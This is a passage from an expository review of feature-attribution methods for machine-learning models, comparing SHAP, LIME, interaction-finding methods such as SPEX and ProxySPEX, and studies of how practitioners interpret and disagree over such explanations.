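| Best fit with pairs | 1 | 0.86 |

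For a product of three features, SHAP gives each feature 1/3. These values correctly divide the output of 1 when all three features are present, but they predict the output badly when only some are present. With two features present, for example, the values sum to 2/3, although the output is 0.

### Gains on long texts and on tables

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on language models. Their method, also called SPEX, searches for interactions and can handle about 1,000 features. They used it on film reviews classified by DistilBERT, a small language model, and on questions that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered from a text. For long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% better than single-feature attributions did. For short inputs, methods that score every group of features up to a fixed size were competitive, but their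 running time rose steeply as the inputs grew.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used four data sets to test a successor to SPEX that takes less compute. The number of queries, meaning runs of the model on altered copies of one input, ranged from $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ for $n$ features.

| Data | Features per input | Model | Queries per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 to 512 words | DistilBERT | 4,100 to 36,900 |
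| Questions on several articles (HotpotQA) | 64 to 128 sentences | Llama | 770 to 7,200 |
| Questions on one passage (DROP) | 256 to 512 words | Llama | 4,100 to 36,900 |
| Captioned photographs | 60 to 85 words and image patches | CLIP | 700 to 4,400 |

On average, ProxySPEX reconstructed outputs about 15% to 25% better than a Lasso, which has only single-feature terms. As the number of queries grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the Lasso had stopped, so much of the Lasso's remaining error probably came from interactions. Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the Lasso because SHAP had done much worse in the earlier work, with $R^2$ below zero.

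SHAP's bad score in that test does not establish that it is wrong about intact reviews, because the test uses half-deleted ones. Deleting each word of a 300-word review with probability one half almost always leaves between 124 and 176 words. KernelSHAP gives most weight to coalitions that are nearly full or nearly empty, and this test practically never includes those.

A second test stays closer to the original text, because each method picks only a small set of features whose removal should change the output most. Removing the sets that ProxySPEX picked changed the output over 20% more than removing the Lasso's. This gain is more relevant to a user who wants to know which words an answer depended on.

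On tabular data the gain can be much smaller. Oh ranked each feature by its effect when all the other features are present, which includes its interactions, then replaced the top-ranked features with background values. This lowered the predicted probability of a random forest that grades wine by 0.146 on average, compared with 0.155 for SHAP's ranking, 0.148 for LIME's and 0.097 for a random one. Oh's ranking scored features one at a time, whereas ProxySPEX chose whole sets, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. But SHAP and LIME seem to lose little on this dataset if the user only needs a ranking.

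### How a sparse search works

With 100 features there are about 79 million groups of up to five. No one can score them all by querying a language model, but nearly all of them have practically no joint effect. SPEX exploits this by writing the output as a sum with one term for each group $T$:

$$f(S)=\sum_T F(T)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|},$$

where $S$ is the set of features present. For the borrower the constant is 0.45, the missed payment's term is −0.2, the debts' term is −0.1, and the pair's is 0.05. These terms convert easily into the usual attributions. Here, multiplying the two single terms by −2 gives the Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.2, and multiplying the pair's term by 4 gives its pure effect of 0.2.

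The search for the large terms has four steps.

1. *Collect sums of terms.* SPEX queries the model on a block of 256 chosen combinations and transforms the outputs into 256 sums, each of which adds up the terms of many groups. A block of two is enough for the borrower. The outputs for neither mark and both marks are 0.2 and 0.8. Half their total is 0.5, the constant plus the pair's term. Half their difference is −0.3, the sum of the two single terms. If most terms are near zero, many sums contain only one large term.
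2. *Identify the group behind each sum.* SPEX repeats the block with some features flipped, deleting them where they were present and restoring them where they were absent. A term changes sign if its group contains an odd number of flipped features. Suppose we number eight features from 0 to 7 in binary, and flip first those with a 1 in the first digit, then those with a 1 in the second, then the third. If a sum changes sign the first and third times only, the pattern 101 points to feature 5.
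3. *Separate larger groups.* The pair of features 1 and 4 would produce the same pattern as feature 5. SPEX therefore uses more flips, about $5\log_2 n$, and chooses them with an error-correcting code of the kind that engineers use to recover garbled messages. This can identify groups of up to five features and tolerates some noise when the groups are smaller.
4. *Subtract and repeat.* SPEX removes each term it has found from the other sums that contain it, which may leave another large term on its own. It also uses three different blocks, because two large terms that share a sum in one block will usually be separate in another.

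The total is about $3\times256\times5\log_2 n$ queries, or 25,500 for 100 features and 38,300 for 1,000. The number grows slowly with the length of the input, but it is large even for 100 features. Butler and colleagues put the total for 100 features at roughly 20,000 queries and call it prohibitive for large models.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries because it relies on another regularity, which is that when a group has a strong joint effect, its subgroups usually have strong terms too. Butler and colleagues took the strongest terms for 20 inputs, removed one feature at a time from each group, and found that over 80% of the resulting subgroups were also among the strongest. They measured this on DistilBERT and CLIP, so the result is weaker evidence about large generative models.

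Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX queries the model on random combinations of features, fits boosted trees to the outputs, and calculates the trees' terms exactly without further queries. It reduced running time by a smaller factor than the number of queries, running about three times as fast as SPEX on DistilBERT and five times as fast on CLIP.

The shortcut can fail in cases like the staircase light, whose only terms are the constant, 1/2, and the pair's, −1/2. A tree chooses one split at a time, and splitting on either switch alone doesn't improve its predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do poorly when strong groups of five lack strong subgroups. SPEX doesn't need strong groups to have strong subgroups, but it can fail if many groups have sizeable terms.

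The direct comparison between the two methods also somewhat favours ProxySPEX. By its own formula, SPEX would need 23,000 to 27,000 queries for the HotpotQA inputs, over three times the largest budget in that experiment. Its weak results on those inputs show that it needs many queries, but they don't show that it finds the wrong interactions when it has enough.

### Software for smaller inputs

For tabular data, users can often calculate interactions without a sparse search. SHAP-IQ, by Fumagalli and colleagues, estimates Shapley interactions of any order by sampling, and the shapiq library includes this and other algorithms. With eight features, the library can evaluate all 256 coalitions.

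Oh tested the library on models trained on noisy samples from functions with known interactions. For a function with k truly interacting pairs, the score is the share of the k top-ranked pairs that truly interact.

| Trained model | n-Shapley values (shapiq) | Exact tree method | Oh's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | not available | 0.86 |

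The shapiq calculation took 0.1 to 1.8 seconds per case, and the exact tree method took 0.01 seconds for boosted trees. Some errors may come from the trained models, which can learn interactions absent from the true function.

Butler and colleagues say that SHAP-IQ does not scale past about 20 features. That limit seems too low for pairs in fast models. When Oh hid five interacting pairs among 10 to 100 features, the SHAP-IQ library recovered 79% to 83% of them in 1 to 11 seconds per case. The limit is more realistic for larger groups or for language models, where each query takes much longer.

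### Interactions inside language models

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a changed version of the classic trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. They asked GPT-4o mini whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, and the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the largest negative attributions to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

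These results suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The interaction is stronger evidence for this than the single words are, since the four words together are typical of that version. This is still a hypothesis, which one could test by replacing the trolley with a shopping cart and asking the model again.

Butler and colleagues tested whether interactions help with a practical task. They took 96 attention heads, components that pass information between words, from three layers of a Llama model. They switched off random subsets of the heads 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They then used ProxySPEX and the Lasso separately to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the model was more accurate with the heads chosen by ProxySPEX than with those chosen by the Lasso. This is good evidence that the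 interactions were real, because these questions played no part in finding them.

### Two meanings of a negative interaction

In a photograph of a dog with a basketball, Kang and colleagues found negative interactions between parts of the dog and interpreted them as redundancy. That is plausible, but a negative interaction can also mean that one feature switches off another's effect. Oh's August 2026 study separates the two cases by examining what the other features do on their own.

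For each feature, the method averages four quantities over background cases:

- the *standalone effect*, which is the change from giving a background case this feature's actual value;
- the *in-context effect*, which is the change from restoring the feature when all the others already have their actual values;
- the *effect of the rest*, which is the change from giving a background case the actual values of all the other features;
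- the *interaction effect*, which is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect.

Take the earlier alarm with both detectors on, and the safe with only the first key turned. With all positions equally likely in the background, the results are:

| Quantity | First detector | First key |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone effect | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| In-context effect | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction effect | −1/4 | −1/4 |
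| Effect of the rest | 1/4 | −1/4 |

Only the last row distinguishes the detector, which is *redundant*, from the key, which is *gated*. Stopping the alarm requires switching off both detectors, while opening the safe requires turning the other key.

The remaining labels are *inactive* for a feature with no relevant effect, *standalone* for one that acts the same way with or without the others, *amplified* for one whose effect the others strengthen, and *reversed* for one whose effect changes sign. With the four kinds of borrower as background, the borrower's missed payment adds 0.2 alone and 0.25 in context, so it is amplified.

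On models trained on functions with known logic, the labels were right in 86% to 88% of cases. Accuracy was lowest for redundant and gated features, at 74% and 76%. A rule that used only a feature's own value and its pair interaction never told these two apart. But when Oh added the summed attributions of the other features to n-Shapley values, accuracy reached 88% to 91%. Users can therefore get similar labels from existing interaction software.

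The study also covers six types of model and eight real data sets, on subjects such as wine, income, house prices and medical insurance. The benefit is clearest in a random forest trained on the insurance data. The interaction raised the predicted cost by an average of 7,198 dollars for smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more, and lowered it by 8,804 dollars for other smokers. A single SHAP value for smoking would merge this interaction with smoking's standalone effect.

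Interactions made up 42% to 79% of the total effect, depending on the data set and model. These shares are probably too high, because the calculation lets positive and negative values cancel only for standalone effects. It averages those effects before taking absolute values, but takes the absolute value of the interaction effect for each background case. Trees can also show spurious interactions for individual background cases, as Oh notes.

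The earlier finding that features with nearly equal SHAP values often had different labels is similarly limited. It covers only the 812 of 3,360 examined features that had a relevant effect and a confident label. For most features in a typical explanation, the extra label would be "inactive" or uncertain.

### Models whose joint terms are visible

One can train an additive model with pairwise terms instead of searching an opaque model for interactions. A reader can inspect the additive model as one curve per feature and one heat map per chosen pair. Enouen and Liu compared ordinary neural networks with additive models, first with only single-feature terms and then with joint terms for small groups of features.

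| Task and measure | Neural network | Single terms only | With joint terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire, error | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Type of forest, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird family, accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

On the two tables, the joint terms more than closed the gap in accuracy. In the bicycle data, the hour and whether it is a working day are an important pair, because commuters create a rush that is absent at weekends. People modelling such data may not have to choose between accuracy and visible interactions.

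The bird images are photographs, and the joint terms cover blocks of up to nine neighbouring patches. The remaining gap suggests that the network combines distant patches or larger groups. Enouen and Liu overstate the result when they conclude that SHAP loses at least 20 percentage points of accuracy here. They measured the accuracy of a separately trained additive model, which a better design might improve, rather than that of SHAP's explanation of the original network.

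An additive model's curves and heat maps need careful reading when features are correlated, because part of a pair's effect can often be moved from its heat map to the single-feature curves without changing the predictions. InstaSHAP, Enouen and Liu's training method, determines how the effect is divided by hiding random features during training and using a term only when all its features are visible. The trained model then estimates conditional Shapley values directly, by dividing each joint term equally among its features. It can't reliably explain why an existing opaque model refused an applicant, since the two models may reach their predictions differently.

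### Reading interaction explanations

Interactions can be hard for people to use even after a method finds them. On film reviews and captioned photographs, ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to reconstruct outputs as well as its full list does. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single-feature attributions, and Kang and colleagues say that going through them by hand can be slow.

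These experiments, like Oh's, evaluate the explanations by calculation, without asking people to use them. The closest they come to human evidence is a comparison with HotpotQA, a dataset in which annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched the marked sentences better than the ten strongest from two exhaustive methods. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest group of three was the three sentences the annotators had marked.

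However, the score is the share of each group's members that the annotators marked, so a method that listed the three sentences separately would get a perfect score without finding any interaction. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises the related objection that the annotations are a flat list while SPEX returns combinations, so agreement between them does not show that the combinations match how people think.

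Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping the list manageable by starting with the ordinary attributions and breaking them down one at a time. With 100 features, a reader who breaks down one attribution sees its individual effect and 99 influences from other features, instead of 4,950 pairs. Oh's labels are shorter, with one word per feature, but they don't name the other feature involved. Researchers could test which display works by showing people the explanations for the alarm and the safe and asking what would happen if someone switched off a detector or turned the second key.

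## How the explanations are used and misread in practice

Calculations can show whether an attribution describes a model correctly, but not what people conclude from it. The evidence on people's conclusions comes mostly from surveys of data scientists and a review of published research. Whether people misread an attribution or feel confident in it doesn't determine whether it is correct.

### What practitioners mean by disagreement

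For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited participants by emailing groups that work on explainable machine learning, so these data scientists probably compare methods more often than most.

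Nearly all of them (24) thought the numbers from different methods could not be compared directly. One reason they gave was that SHAP's attributions sum to the predicted probability. This is slightly wrong, because the attributions sum to the predicted probability minus the reference output.

Most interviewees compared the top features, their order and their signs rather than the numbers. One, who had seen two explanations of a loan denial, would trust the prediction if bankruptcy counted towards the denial but not if it counted against it. Judging a model this way is risky because it assumes that the explanation is correct.

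Krishna and colleagues turned these ideas into six measures. Suppose that two explanations of a loan denial list the same three features:

| Rank | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bankruptcy (+) | Bankruptcy (−) |
| 2 | Debts (+) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Debts (+) |

The measures give very different scores for this pair:

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
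|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features on both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share on both lists in the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

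A claim that two methods agree or disagree therefore means little unless it comes with the measure.

### How often the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, plain gradients, and gradient times input. They drew enough samples that drawing more would hardly have changed the explanations. On the seven-feature COMPAS data, KernelSHAP used all 128 coalitions. Sampling noise, which made repeated runs of one method differ in the earlier experiments, should therefore explain little of the disagreement between methods.

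The researchers trained their models on 70% of the 4,937 defendants in the COMPAS data and tested them on the rest. For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some of the test defendants. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but agreement between these two groups was consistently weaker.

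One would expect that pattern from the formulas. Plain gradients rank features by slope, whereas gradients multiplied by the input rank them by their contribution to the output, and the two orders can differ, as they did for $2x_1+x_2$. Both rankings describe the model correctly, so they do not conflict for a user who knows whether she wants slopes or contributions.

Some of the scores also overstate how much the methods agree. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven COMPAS features and treated agreement below 75% as non-trivial disagreement. Two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average, so a pair of methods can pass on feature agreement while doing barely better than chance. Rank agreement is more informative here because random lists would score only about 14%.

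For text, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical news item. Rank agreement was mostly below 0.1, though random lists would score only about 0.02. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27 and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which ranked segments of the image, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked individual pixels. The difference probably has as much to do with the features as with the methods, because a few large segments are much easier to rank consistently than tens of thousands of pixels. Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as finding a median rank correlation below 0.5, which does not show this range.

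### How practitioners chose between explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and twelve worked in industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. The researchers picked pairs that disagreed strongly by their measures, but in 32% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely agreed.

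When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose either explanation or neither. They chose KernelSHAP's explanation 67% of the time and the one from gradients multiplied by the input 7% of the time. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

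Intuition is a poor guide for finding faults in a model. If the model has learned something absurd, a correct explanation will look absurd, and a reader who prefers a more sensible-looking explanation will miss the fault. One participant thought it unlikely that all the features had counted towards a positive classification, but in an additive model this happens whenever a defendant is worse than average on every risk factor.

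Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered disagreements. Seven of the 14 settled them with personal rules, such as using a favourite method. Five had no clear way to settle them, and two suggested using a metric such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of participants use ad hoc rules or are unsure what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people. The sample is too small to support a percentage for the profession, but it shows that even specialists in these methods often lack a good way to choose between them. A metric would not solve the problem either, because different metrics favour different methods.

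### Later surveys and comparisons

In *From Questions to Insights*, Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025) classified 663 questions about explanation tools, mainly LIME and SHAP, from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. Only 14 questions (2%) were about conflicting explanations, compared with 206 about fitting the tools to a model and 199 about plots. This count contradicts the abstract, which lists disagreement among the most prevalent challenges.

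Roy and colleagues also surveyed 52 practitioners, recruited through personal contacts and social media. In the survey, disagreement between methods ranked first, with 37% saying that it affected their use of the tools most and 42% rating it extremely severe. Roy and colleagues suggest that people solve the technical problems first and notice the inconsistencies later. Another possible reason for the difference is that a software error stops the work and produces a message that users can post, whereas a user who runs only one method never sees a disagreement. The survey also named disagreement as a problem, which may have made it seem more important to participants.

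More recent comparisons of LIME and SHAP give mixed results. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared their overall feature rankings for a credit-risk model, rather than their explanations of single predictions. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features and put 20 of the 28 pairs among those eight in the same order (a reported rank correlation of 0.43). LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The system uses a language model to write a narrative from only the four strongest factors, so switching from LIME to SHAP would remove home ownership from the narrative.

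*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports much closer agreement, with LIME and SHAP agreeing on the top three features in 91.4% of 500 security alerts. The disagreements were concentrated where two features had nearly equal SHAP values, which fits the earlier finding that small errors change the ranking of nearly tied features. This result should be read with caution because the paper describes SHAP's tree explainer as incompatible with the model that produced the alerts.

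These comparisons apply different explainers to the same model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* instead applies SHAP to different models, so its low correlations do not replicate Krishna and colleagues' results.

### Does agreement make an explanation more trustworthy?

Many users run a second method as a check on the first. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool for comparing TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME. It recommends this check and treats agreement as a practical sign of robustness. In German credit data, the three methods gave similar patterns for loan duration, credit amount, checking accounts and some savings categories. For other features and ranges of values, their attributions sometimes differed in size or even direction.

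TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so agreement between them mainly shows that KernelSHAP used enough samples. It does not rule out errors that both methods share. LIME is a more independent check, but it can make the same error as SHAP. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that methods can agree closely and still all be wrong.

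Suppose two switches control a staircase light. If both are up and the reference is both down, SHAP, integrated gradients and an equally weighted LIME fit all give each switch an attribution of zero. A reader who saw all three methods agree could reasonably conclude that the switches do nothing, even though flipping either one changes the light.

But disagreement can be informative. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to how a method fills in absent features and how it treats interactions, and looks for regions of the data in which explanations agree. In the borrower model, for example, one could explain the predictions for people with and without large debts separately. The missed payment adds exactly 0.5 to the risk for people with large debts and 0.3 for those without, so neither group has an interaction left for the methods to divide differently.

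*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes instead to train the model with agreement between explainers as an objective. This would spare users the confusion, but it changes the model to make its explanations match. Matching explanations can still be useless, as they are for someone who wants to switch on the staircase light.

### Data scientists who misread the plots

Readers can misinterpret even a single explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. The tools studied were the SHAP software and InterpretML's generalized additive models, which show each feature's effect as a curve. The data scientists tended to over-trust and misuse both tools, and few could accurately describe what the plots represented.

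This is stronger evidence of how people use explanations than the choices in Krishna and colleagues' study, because the survey was larger and the researchers also watched people use the tools to find problems in data and models. The errors are also hard to blame on a lack of technical background. But this evidence doesn't show whether the attributions in those plots were faithful, and better attributions would not have helped a reader who misunderstood the axes.

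Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, separate failures of the system from failures of interpretation. They count an explanation as successful only if the model is accurate, the explanation is faithful and addresses the user's needs, and the user understands it. Users can misunderstand even a correct explanation if it seems to contradict itself. They cite an earlier user study suggesting that these apparent contradictions are one reason people misunderstand SHAP.

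A driver may expect her car's age and mileage to affect her insurance premium in the same direction, since old cars have usually been driven further. If one gets a positive attribution and the other a negative one, she may suspect an error. The explanation may still be right, because a model can give two correlated features opposite coefficients. Bove and colleagues suggest adding expert knowledge to the display, which could explain why the two differ. They also would not necessarily treat unstable explanations as failures, because a faithful explanation has to change abruptly where the model does.

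They also point out that the organisation giving the explanation may not share the user's interests. A lender that can choose among several methods, each with its own settings, can pick the explanation that makes a refusal look most reasonable without falsifying any numbers. This makes the informal choices in Krishna and colleagues' study more worrying, because an analyst who honestly prefers a method would produce the same sort of document as one who chose it to mislead.

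### Reading a model as if it were the world

Another misreading in published research is to treat the explanations as findings about the data rather than about the model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 700 business papers that cited LIME or SHAP between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 150 had used one of the methods to explain a model, including 109 in what they define as top journals. They found the misreading in 42% of the 150.

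Some of these papers claimed that a feature raised or lowered an outcome because its attribution was positive or negative. Others ranked the features by their importance to the outcome itself. Ragodos and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Berger that recommends machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the standard method of linear regression.

According to Ragodos and colleagues, Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda (2023) claimed that their SHAP explanations showed what actually drives guest satisfaction, and that hotel managers should plan their services around those findings. Basing a manager's plan on a SHAP value requires several inferences, and each one can fail.

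Suppose a guest's rating rises by 0.5 for each point of cleanliness, average cleanliness is 8, and a model has learned this relationship exactly. A guest whose room scored 9 gets an attribution of 0.5 for cleanliness, and a guest whose room scored 7 gets −0.5. The −0.5 is correct, because the second room's cleanliness lowered the rating compared with an average room. But someone who reads the minus sign as the direction of the effect of cleanliness would conclude that cleaner rooms make guests less happy.

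This is the main reason SHAP did badly in Ragodos and colleagues' simulations. They generated data from linear rules and checked whether the attributions matched the true effects in sign, in order and in which features were most important. SHAP and LIME typically failed, and did worse as the number of features grew. They failed even when the model predicted well, the features were independent and nothing relevant was left out.

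The sign test is somewhat unfair to careful users of SHAP, because an analyst who plots all the guests' attributions against cleanliness would see a line with the correct upward slope. Ragodos and colleagues recommend dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from its average, which turns both 0.5 and −0.5 into 0.5, and they found that this brought SHAP closer to the true effects. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also showed promise, but combining LIME and SHAP for one model did not work well.

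Even an accurate explanation of a model can mislead people about the subject being modelled, and this problem is harder to repair. Suppose that hotel guests care only about location, which the data do not include, and that hotels in good locations happen to be cleaner. The model will use cleanliness to predict satisfaction, and its SHAP values will show this accurately, but a manager who hires more cleaners will not make guests more satisfied. Ordinary regression has the same weakness when a relevant variable is missing, and no correction to the attributions can supply that variable. Other cases in which an accurate explanation misleads include the gene lists that changed with the model's regularisation and the blank sample that helped a diagnosis but was unrelated to the illness.

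Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use LIME and SHAP to propose hypotheses and then test them by other means. One could, for example, vary the cleaning schedule in some of the hotels and compare the ratings. The review covers only business research. It shows that the conclusions of the 63 or so papers went beyond their evidence, but it doesn't establish that those conclusions were false, because some features with large attributions surely do matter to customers.

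### Replacing the explanation with a readable model

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. A lender who uses a short formula can show an applicant the whole calculation, and nobody has to check whether a second model represents it faithfully.

The usual objection is that opaque models are more accurate. Krishna and colleagues repeat it in their review of earlier work, but their own tabular experiments give it little support:

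| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 84% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| German credit | 74% | 69% | 75% | 70% |

The participants who struggled to choose between explanations of the COMPAS network were therefore trying to understand a model no more accurate than a logistic regression with seven coefficients. The German credit results come from 200 test cases, so a difference of one percentage point is two people. These are small data sets, and the result doesn't carry over to photographs or long texts. Enouen and Liu's additive models also performed about as well as neural networks on tabular data but much worse on images of birds.

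For decisions about people based on tabular data, the case for trying a readable model first seems strong, but a readable model doesn't remove the human errors. Half of Kaur and colleagues' study concerned generalized additive models, which are readable by design, and data scientists over-trusted and misused them too. The hotel manager could draw the same wrong conclusion about cleanliness from a linear formula.

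Defenders of attributions point to more modest uses. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes no position on the ultimate value of attributions and treats them as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation. A developer who sees that a classifier gives a large attribution to an email header can delete the header and rerun the model, losing only a few minutes if the attribution was misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues' crowd workers improved a text classifier in a similar way, using LIME's explanations to find and remove words irrelevant to the topic.

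An applicant who receives an explanation of a refusal usually can't rerun the model to check it. She may spend a year clearing debts because they had the largest attribution, so an error in the explanation harms her far more than it harms a developer. Rerunning the model also tests only the leads that an explanation provides. A developer who finds nothing suspicious in the attributions has not shown that the model is sound, because a feature can affect the output and still get an attribution of zero.

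### A checklist for reporting attributions

Anyone who publishes attributions can at least state the assumptions behind them. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions, based on a survey of 105 works. They organise the assumptions around five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the conservation rule. Every method depends on one to four of these choices. The conservation rule concerns methods that pass the output back through a network layer by layer, so it doesn't apply to LIME.

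The example of the borrower with a missed payment and large debts shows what the checklist could add. All four explanations below describe the same prediction of 0.8 by the same model.

| Method | Choice to report | Missed payment | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Reference: neither mark | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SHAP | Background: all four kinds of borrower, equally common | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline: missed payment only | 0 | 0.30 |
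| LIME | Weight halves for each changed feature | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Without the second column, the third explanation seems to contradict the others. The column shows that the missed payment gets zero because the comparison is with someone who also missed a payment. It also shows why the two SHAP explanations have different totals, since the average borrower in the second row already has a risk of 0.45.

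Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, because the methods rest on different assumptions. This is right for the table above, but sampling errors or a badly fitted surrogate can make an explanation wrong by its method's own standard. They also cite Bilodeau and colleagues as having proved that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but the theorem is about whether complete and linear attributions can reveal how a model responds to a change.

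The checklist is a proposal, supported by mathematical arguments rather than a trial with readers. It would clearly help a researcher who wants to reproduce a result. The benefit to other readers is less certain, since a person who cannot describe a SHAP plot is unlikely to know what a marginal value function is. In Roy and colleagues' survey, 56% of practitioners strongly agreed that better documentation would make the tools easier to use, but that figure measures what they want rather than whether documentation would prevent mistakes.

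Disclosure also does little to prevent selective reporting. A lender could try all four explanations in the table, give the applicant the one that best suits the lender, and describe that explanation's assumptions accurately. To prevent this, the lender would have to choose the method and the reference before seeing the results, and use both for every applicant.
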